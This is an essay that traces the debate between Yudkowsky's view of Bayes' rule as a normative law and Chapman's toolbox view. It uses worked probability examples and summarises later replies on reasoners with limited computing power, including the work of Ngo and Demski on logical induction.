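# Toolbox-thinking and law-thinking: Yudkowsky's case that Bayes is a law, not a tool

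## Before 2018: Bayes as a law, and Chapman's objections

Toolbox-thinking and law-thinking are two attitudes toward methods of reasoning. A toolbox-thinker keeps a collection of methods, picks among them by context and recognizes no single standard for all of them. A law-thinker holds that some mathematical results, especially those of probability theory and decision theory, set a standard or a limit for every method, whether or not anyone can follow them exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of the web forum LessWrong, contrasted the two in a 2018 post, after a Twitter exchange involving the writer David Chapman. By then the argument was years old and had mostly been about Bayes' rule.

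### Bayes' rule, and three kinds of claim

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing one's mind on evidence. Suppose that one part in a hundred off a production line has a crack, and that a scanner flags 90% of the cracked parts and 9% of the sound ones. Before the scan, the odds that a given part is cracked are 1 to 99. A flag is ten times as probable from a cracked part as from a sound one (0.90 divided by 0.09), and this number is the likelihood ratio. To update, multiply:

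posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 99) × 10 = 10 : 99

That is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The flag is decent evidence, and the part is still probably fine.

The starting odds are the prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. The hypothesis space is the set of possibilities over which the reasoner spreads those probabilities, here just "cracked" and "sound". If the scanner also reacts to grease, and nobody listed "sound but greasy", more scanning will never lead the inspector to it, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the possibilities already listed. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If scrapping a part costs $5 and shipping a cracked one costs $40, then shipping a flagged part costs $3.67 on average, so the inspector should ship it rather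 than scrap it.

The dispute also draws on a distinction from the psychology of judgment. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Jonathan Baron (2012) separates descriptive models, which explain how people judge and choose, from normative models, which are standards for evaluating their judgments and choices, and prescriptive models, which are designs for improving them. For example, a descriptive model of how new employees choose a pension plan would include people's tendency to stay with the default, even when another option is as good or better. By the normative standard, the right plan is the one with the highest expected utility for the employee. The prescription need not involve any calculation. The firm can make a diversified portfolio the default, since employees will tend to stay with it.

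Baron dates the three-way split to the 1980s, when he and two other sets of authors arrived at it independently. He notes that most normative models in his field are standards for judging an answer, not procedures for reaching one. Someone who treats the standard as a procedure may end up worse off, because the time spent calculating reduces utility. *Thinking and Deciding: A Chapter by Chapter Review*, a LessWrong review of Baron's textbook, remarked that the forum had often focused only on the normative, though the prescriptive seemed the most useful.

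### Tools and laws in "Beautiful Probability"

Yudkowsky's early statement of the law view, *Beautiful Probability* (2008), starts from a puzzle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes posed in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990). Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other had staked their reputation on the treatment and resolved to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both happen to stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. The puzzle is whether we should draw different conclusions from the two experiments.

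Under the older statistical procedures, we may have to draw different conclusions from the two hospitals' results, and one can count as significant where the other does not. A significance test asks how probable results at least this extreme would be under some baseline hypothesis, and the stopping rule determines which results were possible. The stopping rule doesn't affect the Bayesian result. If the true cure rate is p, the probability of the data is a constant times p^70 × (1 − p)^30. The constant differs between the hospitals because it counts the orders in which the cures could have arrived, but it is the same for every p, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. For a cure rate of 70% against one of 60%, the ratio in both hospitals is (0.7/0.6)^70 × (0.3/0.4)^30, or about 8.7 to 1 in favor of the higher rate. A non-Bayesian can answer that the second researcher's policy would mislead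 more often over a career. That may well be true of the policy, but the Bayesian is asking what the results from these hundred patients show about the cure rate.

Yudkowsky expected the other side to dismiss disagreements between statistical tools by saying that different tools, like hammers and screwdrivers, have different strengths, and this bothered him. He wrote that old-school statisticians think in tools, while Bayesians think in laws. He took from Jaynes the point that Bayesian results are theorems in one consistent system, so any two valid derivations must agree, just as 10 + 10 comes to 20 however one splits it up. Jaynes saw probability as the logic of uncertain cases, and opened the first chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory* with a remark by James Clerk Maxwell to the same effect.

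Consistency alone would not make probability theory special, since there might be several consistent systems. But in 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued, in what is now called Cox's theorem, that any way of representing degrees of belief that meets certain conditions must be ordinary probability on a different scale. In Jaynes's version, the conditions were that real numbers represent plausibility, that the rules agree qualitatively with common sense, and that they are consistent. Yudkowsky added that whatever is not Bayesian must fail one of these conditions, and that failing exposes the reasoner to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Baron's example of incoherence is someone who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a contest and Y a 0.7 chance. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if X wins and 70 cents for the same ticket on Y, a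 total of $1.30 for two tickets that together can never pay more than a dollar.

Treating Bayes as a law doesn't require anyone to carry out the full calculation, which is often intractable. Yudkowsky compared it to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine. No real engine running between the same two temperatures can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, and thermodynamics still applies to cars even though you can't put a Carnot engine in one. Approximate methods, he argued, work to the extent that they approximate the Bayesian answer. Plain linear regression gives the best single estimate for someone who assumes bell-curve noise and a flat prior. The regularized version, which often does better in practice, corresponds to a bell-curve prior on the weights.

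A rival method may still win if it uses knowledge that the Bayesian left out, but the Bayesian should then add that knowledge and will match it. This makes the claim hard to refute by example, because a Bayesian can always say the winning method relied on a hidden prior. "Better" also has to mean better on average by the reasoner's own prior, so an exact Bayesian with a bad enough prior can lose to a crude rule of thumb.

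### Chapman's complaint, and Alexander's reply

Chapman earned a doctorate in AI at MIT and later left the field. His first post on what he called "pop Bayesianism" (2013) responded to a video in which Julia Galef, a prominent advocate of Bayesian thinking, explained how it had changed the way she thought. He strongly agreed that everyone should learn probability. But he thought the formula was almost never usable in daily life, and without it he found little in the message beyond "don't be so sure of your beliefs", which he called common sense. He also worried that the mathematics might make people more confident than they should be.

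The fuller case is in Chapman's *How to think real good* (2013). Bayes' rule, he argued there, solves a small and easy problem. Before anyone can use it, someone has to say what the hypotheses are, what counts as evidence, how to recognize it, and which actions are open. The rest is arithmetic. A Bayesian might reply that one should just consider every hypothesis. But for every grain of sand in the universe there is the hypothesis that this grain alone causes manic depression. Nobody tests those, and quite right too, but it was background understanding that struck them off the list and no theorem of probability. (The Bayesian can say that they all get tiny priors. This seems true, and it moves the question to where the tiny priors came from.)

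Chapman's strongest example comes from drug discovery, where he worked in the early 1990s. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, and his team wanted a statistical method for predicting which untested molecules would fit. Existing methods described a molecule by which of its atoms bond to which, and failed because fit depends on shape. One academic group described shape by dividing space into small cubes and recording which ones lay inside the molecule, but cubes small enough to be useful were so numerous that the statistical model overfitted. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of a few fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface, and this better description dramatically improved the predictions.

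Chapman also offered a method from his master's thesis on robot planning as an example of rationality without Bayes. In one problem, a robot has to put a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one, moving one block at a time. If it starts with red on green, it gets stuck. Chapman found a general method using modal logic and no probabilities. But the example proves less than he wanted, because expected utility still ranks the plans. The ranking is trivial, since every outcome is certain, and it doesn't help the robot find a plan.

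Chapman also objected to using one number to represent several kinds of uncertainty: chaos, faulty sensors, causes that drift over time, rough models, and the reasoner's own limits. Most of these look manageable, since statisticians routinely use probability to model chaotic weather and drifting causes. The reasoner's own limits are harder to account for, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2017.

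The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered in August 2013 with *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. He contrasted Bayesianism with two other ways of holding beliefs and did not try to defend the formula. An "Aristotelian" thinks that statements are true or false and that believing without proof is cheating. The second type, which Alexander named after the writer Robert Anton Wilson, sees that nothing is certain and concludes that one should believe nothing. For Alexander, Bayesianism is the habit of believing things to a degree and adjusting that degree as the evidence changes.

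Alexander thought people can rely on common sense to handle uncertainty inside their comfort zone but need a theory when they leave it. He recalled a discussion from his medical training about whether to commit a man who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. Another student said that any chance of suicide was reason enough. Alexander objected that there is some chance of suicide for anybody, and the student laughed.

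Chapman replied in the comments that Bayesianism wasn't wrong, only extremely limited. He thought the word was nearly empty if it meant not being an idiot, and that there were few occasions for it if it meant applying Bayes' rule. One commenter answered that Jaynes had derived the rule from requirements not much stronger than not being an idiot, so the two meanings were close. This answer treats Bayes as a law, and it is better than Alexander's, which in effect defended Bayes as a useful habit. Chapman conceded in the same thread that Bayes is right for updating numerical beliefs, technical quibbles aside, but denied that this is most of what we do when we figure things out.

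### Does probability theory extend logic?

Chapman challenged the mathematics in a later essay, *Probability theory does not extend logic*, which was online by late 2016. Jaynes had called the rules of probability the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. Chapman replied that they extend only a very weak sort of logic.

Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but does not represent their internal structure. It can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it treats the three statements as unrelated letters. Predicate logic adds that structure, with variables, relations between objects, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Probability theory extends propositional logic with rules such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which reduce to propositional logic when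 the probabilities are 0 or 1. Cox's theorem covers only propositional logic, as Cox himself made clear. Chapman argued that probability theory has no counterpart to the quantifiers.

Chapman gave an example based on the common belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 0.99 probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 probable that Harold is, with only a 0.01 chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. This should lower our belief in the general statement, but Chapman held that the question of how much lies outside probability theory. He was just as doubtful about sentences that put a probability inside a quantifier inside another probability, such as "it is 0.8 probable that, for anything at all, its chance of being a boojum if it is a snark is 0.4". It is unclear, for instance, whether the inner statement is false if the real figure is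 0.400001. He wrote that no general theory of such mixtures exists.

*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply from November 2016, attributed most of this to notation and the ambiguity of English. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2018 post gave a sharper rebuttal. In a finite world of known objects, "every" is a long "and", and "some" is a long "or", so the fathers question becomes a question about a long conjunction. Even there, the commenter pointed out, the size of one update does not determine the size of another. Suppose some evidence raises P(A) from 0.5 to 0.9. If A implies B, then P(A and B) also rises to 0.9, but if A rules out B, it stays at zero. The result depends on the prior over the combinations. So whatever gap Chapman had found also exists in propositional logic.

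This seems right, and in the fathers case probability arithmetic can do more than Chapman allowed. Suppose that, on the same evidence, there is a 0.99 probability that Arthur is a father of Edward, a 0.99 probability that Harold is, and a 0.99 probability that Arthur and Harold are different individuals. Then the probability that all three claims are true is at least 0.97. If Edward is a vertebrate, the three claims together contradict the general statement, so its probability can be at most 0.03. The snark sentence can also be read in an ordinary way, with 0.4 as a guess at an unknown proportion. A statistician would put a prior over the possible values of that proportion, as with a coin of unknown bias.

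Infinite domains are more difficult. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, and then Scott and Krauss, with adapting the model theory of modern logic to probability in the 1960s, so more work had been done than Chapman's essay suggests. But it is easy to pick a prior that fails. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's best-known system gave universal laws about an infinite domain a probability of zero, which no finite amount of evidence can raise.

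Kevin Van Horn, a defender of Jaynes, agreed with Chapman in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017) that probability theory does not extend predicate logic. He had thought this too obvious to mention; in his view, predicate logic is for building the models. He still defended Cox's theorem. When a reader of his reply objected that Cox assumes a single number for each proposition, while some rival systems use a pair, Van Horn pointed to a newer theorem that derives the single number from the requirement that the extended logic keep certain properties of propositional logic. Chapman listed faults in Cox's original proof, which needed repairs, but he too thought Cox was probably right in practice, since he knew of no rival system that had proved very useful.

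A Bayesian could in principle give a probability to every clear statement in Chapman's technical argument. But the argument does weaken Jaynes's claim to have the rules for every kind of inference. Somebody has to decide that the world contains fathers and offspring before there are any possible worlds to assign prior probabilities to, and Cox's theorem doesn't help with that decision. Yudkowsky's law still holds if the reasoner has a hypothesis space, a prior and the likelihoods. Bayes' rule then determines the update, and no other tool does better on average, as judged by the reasoner's own beliefs. Chapman argued in 2013 that people seldom start with those three things, and nothing in *Beautiful Probability* contradicts him.

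## The 2018 post and its argument

By the spring of 2018, Chapman was arguing about rationalism in general, not only Bayes. On Twitter he defined it as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion for judging thinking and acting as correct or optimal. He wrote that a rationalism includes the promise of "one weird trick" that guarantees the best result, and the view that everyone ought to think that way. The trick itself is not always specified, and some rationalisms include only the claim that there must be one. Graham Rowe, another participant, asked whether rationalists see the world entirely through rationality, while "meta-rationalists" treat it as one tool among many. Chapman answered that this was more or less right, though he thought rationalists only say that they ought to see the world that way.

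Galef, whose video had prompted Chapman's first post on Bayesianism, didn't recognize the "one weird trick". She thought there is one correct normative model in theory. No single rule can approximate it in practice, she said, but we can look for collections of tricks that seem to bring us closer, such as taking more small risks. Chapman replied that rationality is not one well-defined thing but a bag of tricks. Galef then quoted a paper to the effect that the best prescription for people isn't always to reason by the normative model. Chapman hadn't seen Baron's distinction between normative and prescriptive, and he thought it might be the key. But he suspected they might still disagree about whether a normative theory is a good thing if nobody can achieve it, even in principle.

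Yudkowsky used this exchange as the main example in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, posted to LessWrong on May 31, 2018. He recast it as an argument between two characters he admits are stereotypes. Msr. Toolbox finds likelihood ratios an interesting technique but would be very surprised if one calculation were best for every paper. Msr. Lawful answers that the Bayesian update is optimal even when nobody can compute it. Msr. Lawful cites the coherence theorems, which supposedly show that anyone who departs from probability theory is following a dominated strategy (some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one). Msr. Toolbox takes this as a recipe to follow on every occasion, and can't see what anyone would do with an "ideal" method except use it.

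Yudkowsky suspected that law-thinkers also misunderstand toolbox-thinkers. When a toolbox-thinker recommends a method and adds that it isn't the one true answer, a law-thinker may suspect the speaker of presenting the method as correct and calling it "just one tool" only when challenged. He also granted that toolbox-thinkers aren't lecturing imaginary people, since many people do think they have the one true recipe and have no standard by which to prove it.

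### The maze

Yudkowsky explained the difference with a maze. Any maze that you can get through has a shortest path, or a few that nearly tie, but knowing this doesn't help you choose a branch at a junction. If you have a poor memory, you may do best with the left-hand rule, which is to keep your left hand on the wall as you walk. The rule will get you out if connected walls join the start to the exit, though you may go down many dead ends first.

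If the owner of the maze truthfully tells you that the right-hand turn here is on the shortest path, you may still be wiser to turn left. If you break the rule even once, your hand may end up on a free-standing block of walls that doesn't connect to the exit, and you will circle that block forever when you go back to following the rule.

So the best recipe you have may not put you on the shortest path, and when you see the gap, you know there is room for improvement. Yudkowsky imagined that seeing it might inspire someone to write a phone app that counts steps and maps the maze. The app is better because it makes the walk shorter, and we can measure that without knowing how the app works. It doesn't matter how many of its turns match the ideal ones. The improvements also have a limit, because with a map from the maze's owner you could walk the shortest path itself.

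A toolbox-thinker could accept all this and still refuse to mention a shortest path, comparing recipes only with one another. Yudkowsky argued that this refusal gives up a useful tool, because thinking about an ideal solution and what separates us from it is sometimes the quickest way to a better recipe.

This is a good answer for mazes. An ordinary maze has only finitely many routes that never double back, so one of them must be the shortest. But not every ranking has a top. There is no largest number, for example. Showing that there is a best way to reason from evidence takes a separate argument. Yudkowsky was also more tentative about whether there are laws for choosing among recipes, which is most of what a toolbox-thinker cares about. He wrote that a law-thinker will suspect there are, and will meanwhile use whatever chaotic-seeming advice works.

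### Laws as facts

In the last step of his argument, Yudkowsky suggested that readers who are "allergic" to ideals try to understand laws as facts instead. The triangle inequality is the fact that going straight from A to C is never longer than going by way of B. It holds whatever your situation, "even if you own a bicycle", but the advice to walk straight from A to C follows only if you want a shorter walk, know which turn is which, don't need to avoid stairs and have no faster way of getting there.

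Yudkowsky treated the Carnot engine the same way. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of its heat into work, whether or not anyone admires the Carnot engine. The limit may suggest improvements, such as reducing the heat that escapes from the combustion chamber. Thermodynamics still holds during a tennis match, even though that is a bad time to think about it. Yudkowsky made an exception for the question of what a flourishing universe would be like, where he supposed there is no deeper fact beneath the ideal.

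The corresponding fact about evidence, he wrote, is that no other update gets a higher expected score than the Bayesian one. Suppose that two hypotheses start at even odds and that the evidence favors the first with a likelihood ratio of 4. The posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Let the score be the natural logarithm of whatever probability you gave to the hypothesis that turns out to be true, so that zero is perfect. If you report a probability of q for the first hypothesis, then

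expected score = 0.8 × ln(q) + 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability reported | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.592 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | −0.545 |

The maximum is at exactly 0.8. You lose by going further than the evidence warrants, and also by not going far enough.

The best probability to report depends on which score you use. Baron lists scoring formulas among the normative models for probability judgments, and notes that several may apply to the same case. If the penalty is the square of the distance between your report and the truth (1 or 0), then 0.8 is still best. If the penalty is the plain distance, you do best by reporting 1, as if you were certain. Statisticians call a score "proper" if it rewards people for reporting what they actually believe. Yudkowsky's claim depends on using a proper score, which makes it a little less surprising than it sounds.

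The bigger qualification, which also applied to *Beautiful Probability*, is that "higher" means higher by the reasoner's own prior and likelihoods, which supply the weights 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula. If the evidence is stronger than the reasoner thinks, and the first hypothesis turns out to be true in 90% of such cases, the careful Bayesian who reports 0.8 will average −0.362, and someone who says 0.9 on a hunch will average −0.325.

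The Carnot limit, by contrast, depends on two temperatures that anyone can check with a thermometer, not on anyone's beliefs. An engineer who thinks a 600-kelvin boiler is at 500 will calculate a limit of 40% and may be puzzled when the engine runs at 45%, which is below the true limit of 50%. The comparison with Bayes more or less holds where there are stable frequencies to measure. On a production line, for example, no method that uses only the scanner's flag can do better in the long run than reporting the actual share of flagged parts that are cracked.

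The comparison with thermodynamics is weaker for one-off questions, such as whether a new scientific theory is true, because a prior can't be measured the way temperature can. Two people with different priors will have different best updates, each best by that person's own beliefs. Bayes is still a law in Yudkowsky's sense, but it covers only what follows from a reasoner's beliefs, and the comparison makes it sound broader. The maze comparison has the same problem, because an expected score depends on the reasoner, while Yudkowsky stressed that a path's length doesn't depend on the walker.

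### The dangers that Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky also wrote a reply for the toolbox-thinker, though he wasn't sure a real one would accept it. The reply is that nobody can see the shortest path, but everyone knows it is supposed to be good, so people will start using the idea to praise whatever recipe they already follow. They will also forget its conditions and tell someone in a wheelchair to take the "best path" when it includes a flight of stairs. They won't think of cycling around the maze, which is farther but much easier, and a helicopter overhead will baffle them because their definition of a path didn't allow for one.

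In his last example, a law-thinking trader assumes that mortgage defaults are independent because the math is neater, proves that the safest slice of a mortgage-backed security will almost never default, and brings down the firm. That assumption can matter a great deal, as some invented numbers show. Take 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top slice that loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 50 million. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and that each mortgage has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the top slice now loses money about one time in ten. The trader's proof was valid, and the security was very safe under the trader's own model.

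Yudkowsky answered that law-thinkers do sometimes make these mistakes, and that those who do need a lecture on having a diverse toolbox. He added that not everyone needs the same lecture, and that toolbox-thinkers, of all people, should be sensitive to context. His reply is funny and mostly fair, but the toolbox-thinker's warning depends on how often ideals mislead the people who hold them, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence about that.

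### The first replies

Yudkowsky ended his answer by calling the two styles "metatools in the metatoolbox" and saying that people are better off if they can use both. One commenter objected that a metatool is still a tool, so if we should choose between the styles by context, toolbox-thinking has won. Another replied that that depends on what "toolbox-thinking" means. If it means that people shouldn't base all their daily decisions on one simple algorithm, Yudkowsky agreed with it. He would clearly reject the claim that people should never think in terms of exceptionless rules, and very probably also the milder claim that such rules are useful only in unusual cases.

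The objection applies to Yudkowsky's wording but not to his argument, because the triangle inequality is true even when we choose not to think about it. A third commenter asked whether a toolbox-thinker really differs from a law-thinker who is careful about context. In day-to-day behavior, they may not differ much. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on law-thinking, a toolbox-thinker may also use Bayes' theorem, without treating it as a normative standard. The difference should show when a favorite method works well and nobody knows why. The law-thinker will want to know how far it falls short of the best possible result, a question that may be meaningless to a toolbox-thinker.

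Another objection was that Yudkowsky had missed the real case against law-thinking, which is that it mistakes the map for the territory. On this view, law-thinkers treat one of their models as if it were the world, so they underestimate what can go wrong when they optimize for something in the model, such as Euclidean distance. One commenter recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about real mazes. In 1937 a researcher named Young tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept going back to the door where the food had been before. Young painted the doors alike, masked the smells and covered up the lights, and the rats could still tell which door it was. They knew the place by the sound of the floor, and Young had to lay the corridor in sand to fool them. By Feynman's account, later researchers took none of these precautions.

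Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by writing of "nearly-Euclidean" mazes and saying that there is a shortest path once you define distance. But somebody has to define it and check that the building fits the definition. His examples also mix two kinds of law. The Carnot limit is a discovery about the physical world, while the triangle inequality and the scoring result are theorems, which apply to a particular building or body of evidence only if their premises hold there. Treating both kinds as facts makes it easy to forget the theorems' premises, as the mortgage trader did.

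Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Chapman. One quoted tweets in which Chapman said that by "rationalists" he primarily meant a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks, not the LessWrong community. He had in mind above all the logical positivists of the early 20th century, who hoped to base all knowledge on logic and observation. He even thought much of the community's best work was meta-rational. But Chapman had also written that LessWrong sometimes presents Bayesian probability as the main tool for accurate thinking, when it is only a small part of what people need. A commenter thought the phrase "main tool" showed exactly the confusion Yudkowsky had described.

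Chapman's use of the word "system" also caused confusion. One commenter suggested reading him with an unspoken "human" in front of such words, and another traced the idea to *A first lesson in meta-rationality*, Chapman's essay about picture puzzles called Bongard problems. The solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right, and must work out the rule that separates them. Chapman held that no system will find the rule. By a system he meant, roughly, rules that a person can consciously follow and that fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. He expected the objection that whatever people do to solve these puzzles must be an algorithm, and therefore a system. His answer was that if a person is an algorithm, it is probably far too vast and strange to count as a system in this sense.

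On this definition, much of the disagreement goes away. When Chapman says that no system guarantees the best result, he means that there is no perfect recipe, and Yudkowsky and Galef agree. The commenter who suggested this reading still disliked Chapman's way of talking, because it blurs the line between what is impossible and what is only impossible for us. Someone else preferred Chapman's wording and thought that people who talk about impractical ideals should be the ones to add a label.

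But the disagreement is also partly about substance. The chapter *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, from Chapman's online book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, dates in its present form from 2020 or later. It sets out seven claims about rationality, from weak to strong. Chapman accepts that it is better to be rational than irrational, and that systematic methods often work. Like Galef, he rejects the strongest claim, that a single master method guarantees an optimal result. But he also rejects the more modest claim that some criterion defines rationality and that we should conform to it as closely as we can. He says there is no fixed criterion. The mathematics behind such claims may be beyond dispute, but he argues that nothing can guarantee the result of applying it, because the world is "nebulous", meaning that its objects and categories have no sharp edges.

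Yudkowsky's maze example also counts against part of that modest claim. A walker who tries at each turn to match the shortest path as closely as possible may circle a block of walls forever. Yudkowsky defends a standard for judging the whole walk, and Chapman doubts that there is such a standard for thinking.

Chapman adds that his concern is that rationalism misleads people in practice, and he doesn't much care whether it is false as an abstract theory. His evidence is the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the work. He blames the misuse of rational methods. He may be right, but that doesn't clearly favor his side, because the method researchers most often misused was the significance test, one of the tools Msr. Toolbox defends in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

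## 2018 to 2024: can a law apply to a reasoner that cannot compute it?

A year before Yudkowsky's post, the blogger nostalgebraist (2017) published an essay against what he called strong Bayesianism. He defined this as the view that priors and updates are the only correct way to learn from evidence, and that science works because scientists are being Bayesian whether they realize it or not. He thought weak Bayesianism, the view that priors and updates are very often the right tool for statistics, might well be true. When the essay was discussed on LessWrong after Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called strong Bayesianism a straw man and quoted the post in response. Nostalgebraist disagreed, writing that people can seldom state a practical problem in the form the theorems require, so there is usually no definite answer to whether they followed the law.

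### Beliefs that don't fit the theorems

A die easily fits the required form. There are six outcomes, every hypothesis is a set of them, and "odd number" gets 3/6 by counting. To treat "Trump will be re-elected in 2020" the same way, someone would have to list, in terms of subatomic physics, the possible worlds in which it is true. People instead have a handful of hypotheses they have thought about, plus logical knowledge that they use only when two hypotheses come up together. Someone might give a 98% chance that California will be a US state in 2100 and, on another occasion, a 98% chance that the United States will still exist then. Together those answers leave no chance that the country survives without California, which the same person would surely think possible.

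More computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, because this person has no single set of probabilities from which anyone could work out the right update. A maze, by contrast, has a shortest path whether or not the walker can find it.

The commenter answered that the optimality of Bayes might be like a fact about halting oracles, imaginary devices that can determine whether any computer program will ever stop. No real computer can do this. A machine with a halting oracle could decide which statements of arithmetic are provable, which is true and useful to know, though nobody would design a theorem prover that way. In nostalgebraist's view, this was correct but defended only a weak claim. Almost any piece of mathematics might turn out to bear on real decisions somehow, and Jaynes had claimed much more than that for Bayes. He also pointed out that putting beliefs into the required form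 takes time and effort, so whether to do it is itself a decision.

He asked for a concrete use, and the commenter gave several. If you can calculate a likelihood ratio but can't settle on a prior, you can apply Bayes' rule to every prior you find plausible. With a ratio of 1,000, priors from 10% to 50% lead to posteriors between 99.1% and 99.9%. Bayes is also useful as a check. If you expect to be more confident of something next month than you are now, your current probability is wrong.

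The second use shows a limit to the objection. Anyone who thinks California is more likely to be a US state than the United States is to exist has broken the rules of probability, and we can tell without listing possible worlds. It is much harder to tell which of the two probabilities to change.

Another commenter thought ordinary updating would fix that. You would start by treating the two statements as independent and giving each a probability of 98%. When you noticed that the first implies the second, you would rule out the case where California is a state of a country that doesn't exist, and rescale the rest. The probability of the California statement would fall to 97.96%, and that of the United States statement would rise to 99.96%. But nostalgebraist objected that nobody held that prior, because you can't assign a probability to the impossible case without noticing that it is impossible.

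He then wrote some code to try longer chains. Take ten statements, each of which implies the next, and start them all at 0.7 and independent. There are 1,024 combinations of true and false, and the implications rule out all but 11 of them: the one where every statement is false, and the ten where the statements are true from some point onward. The last statement is false only if all ten are, so

P(last is false) = 0.3^10 / (0.3^10 + 0.3^9 × 0.7 + … + 0.7^10) ≈ 0.00012

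The probability of the last statement has risen from 0.7 to 0.99988, and that of the first has dropped to about 0.57. The reasoner has learned only how the ten statements are related, and nothing about the world.

Suppose the statements are that tomorrow's high will pass 30°C, that it will pass 29°C, and so on down to 21°C. One cold front would make all ten false, but the independent prior treats these as ten unrelated failures. This is the mortgage trader's mistake again, a fault in the prior, not in Bayes' rule. But to choose a better prior, the reasoner has to know how the statements are related, which the procedure was supposed to let it learn along the way.

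The commenter blamed the result on filtered evidence. If someone flips a coin ten times and shows you only the heads, you will overestimate the coin's bias unless you allow for possible selection. Likewise, you should allow for the possibility that someone is showing you only the statements along one chain. The reply was that even when logical facts arrive in a fair order, they can bunch together by chance and push a probability far up or down. One known prior was unaffected by the order, but it fitted badly with mathematical intuition. Many people doubt that P = NP (that whenever a solution is easy to check, it is also easy to find) because so many of the ways it could have been true have failed, but under that prior such failures don't count against it.

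### Imitating the ideal

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo took up the definition of strong Bayesianism in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He began with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary AI, which is just a gigantic lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would behave like an ideal superintelligence, but you wouldn't study it to understand advanced AI, because it does nothing like thinking. Ngo argued that the same is true of the ideal Bayesian. The standard version is Solomonoff induction, which spreads its prior over all possible computer programs, favoring short ones, and so in effect simulates every way the universe could be. In his view, this is a different type of thing from reasoning and only happens to give the same answers in the infinite limit.

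This is a good argument against using the ideal as a picture of how a mind works, but a weaker one against using it as a standard. Chess players already have a small Blockhead, a set of tables with the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables don't think, but they are excellent for finding a grandmaster's mistakes. Unlike the ideal, though, the chess tables have been computed.

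Ngo's other argument is a dialogue in which Alice tries to follow Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should spend time on evil demons, since an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, and whether she should work out her probabilities to as many digits as possible. She also asks whether she can stop testing her predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making them in advance. Bob says no each time, for common-sense reasons. His remaining advice includes starting from base rates and updating often, which Ngo thinks would be just as useful if it weren't based on any ideal.

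One commenter gave a case on the other side, from work on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The commenter realized that, under years of patches, the code was multiplying a prior by evidence. It contained two exponents that had no good reason to differ, but engineers had let them vary to fit the data. This had seemed to improve the checker only because some of the test data was also in the training data. After the team fixed the test and made the exponents equal, the checker worked quite a bit better, though the exponents still weren't 1, the value exact Bayes requires. This is only one anecdote, but here knowing the ideal helped someone see where to look, as Yudkowsky said it could.

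### Standards that a limited reasoner can meet

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called what Alice was doing cargo-culting, which means imitating a more capable agent in ways that don't help. In July 2020 he distinguished two ways to use the theorems behind probability and utility. One is to treat the ideal as a bound on what any reasoner can do, like the Carnot engine. The other is to treat the axioms as principles that you accept and follow. Demski called the first very useful but argued for the second. He wanted standards of rationality that a limited agent can fully meet.

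His reason was that we lack a theory of what it means to approximate the ideal. You can't minimize your distance from ideal behavior, because you would have to compute the ideal to measure the distance. Copying one part of an optimal policy without the rest can leave you worse off, as when Yudkowsky's walker abandons the left-hand rule to make one correct turn.

The axioms don't help with this, since they only show that something is inconsistent. Suppose you value an event at 4.2 units of utility, then split it into two parts and value those at 1.1 and 3.4, which comes to 4.5. Most people would trust the sum and correct the 4.2. If you had reached a conclusion by ignoring a base rate, you would correct the conclusion and keep the base rate. These repairs seem right, but Demski knew of no general theory that explains why.

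A commenter proposed a standard of rationality that a law-thinker might like. Suppose an ideal agent with your values had to choose a program for you to become, from among those small enough to run on your brain. The higher it ranks a program, the more rational that program is. This defines a best program for a limited reasoner, which partly answers the complaint about Blockhead. But as the commenter admitted, nobody can compute this ideal either.

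Demski had noticed that a really good theory of approximation can push the ideal into the background. His main example was logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience: the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coherent reasoner must therefore give "this twelve-digit number is prime" a probability of 1 or 0 before doing any arithmetic. Demski had designed an ideal prior for logical statements that a computer could approximate. When two colleagues improved it, they noticed that the approximation itself had a good property. Research on such properties led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016.

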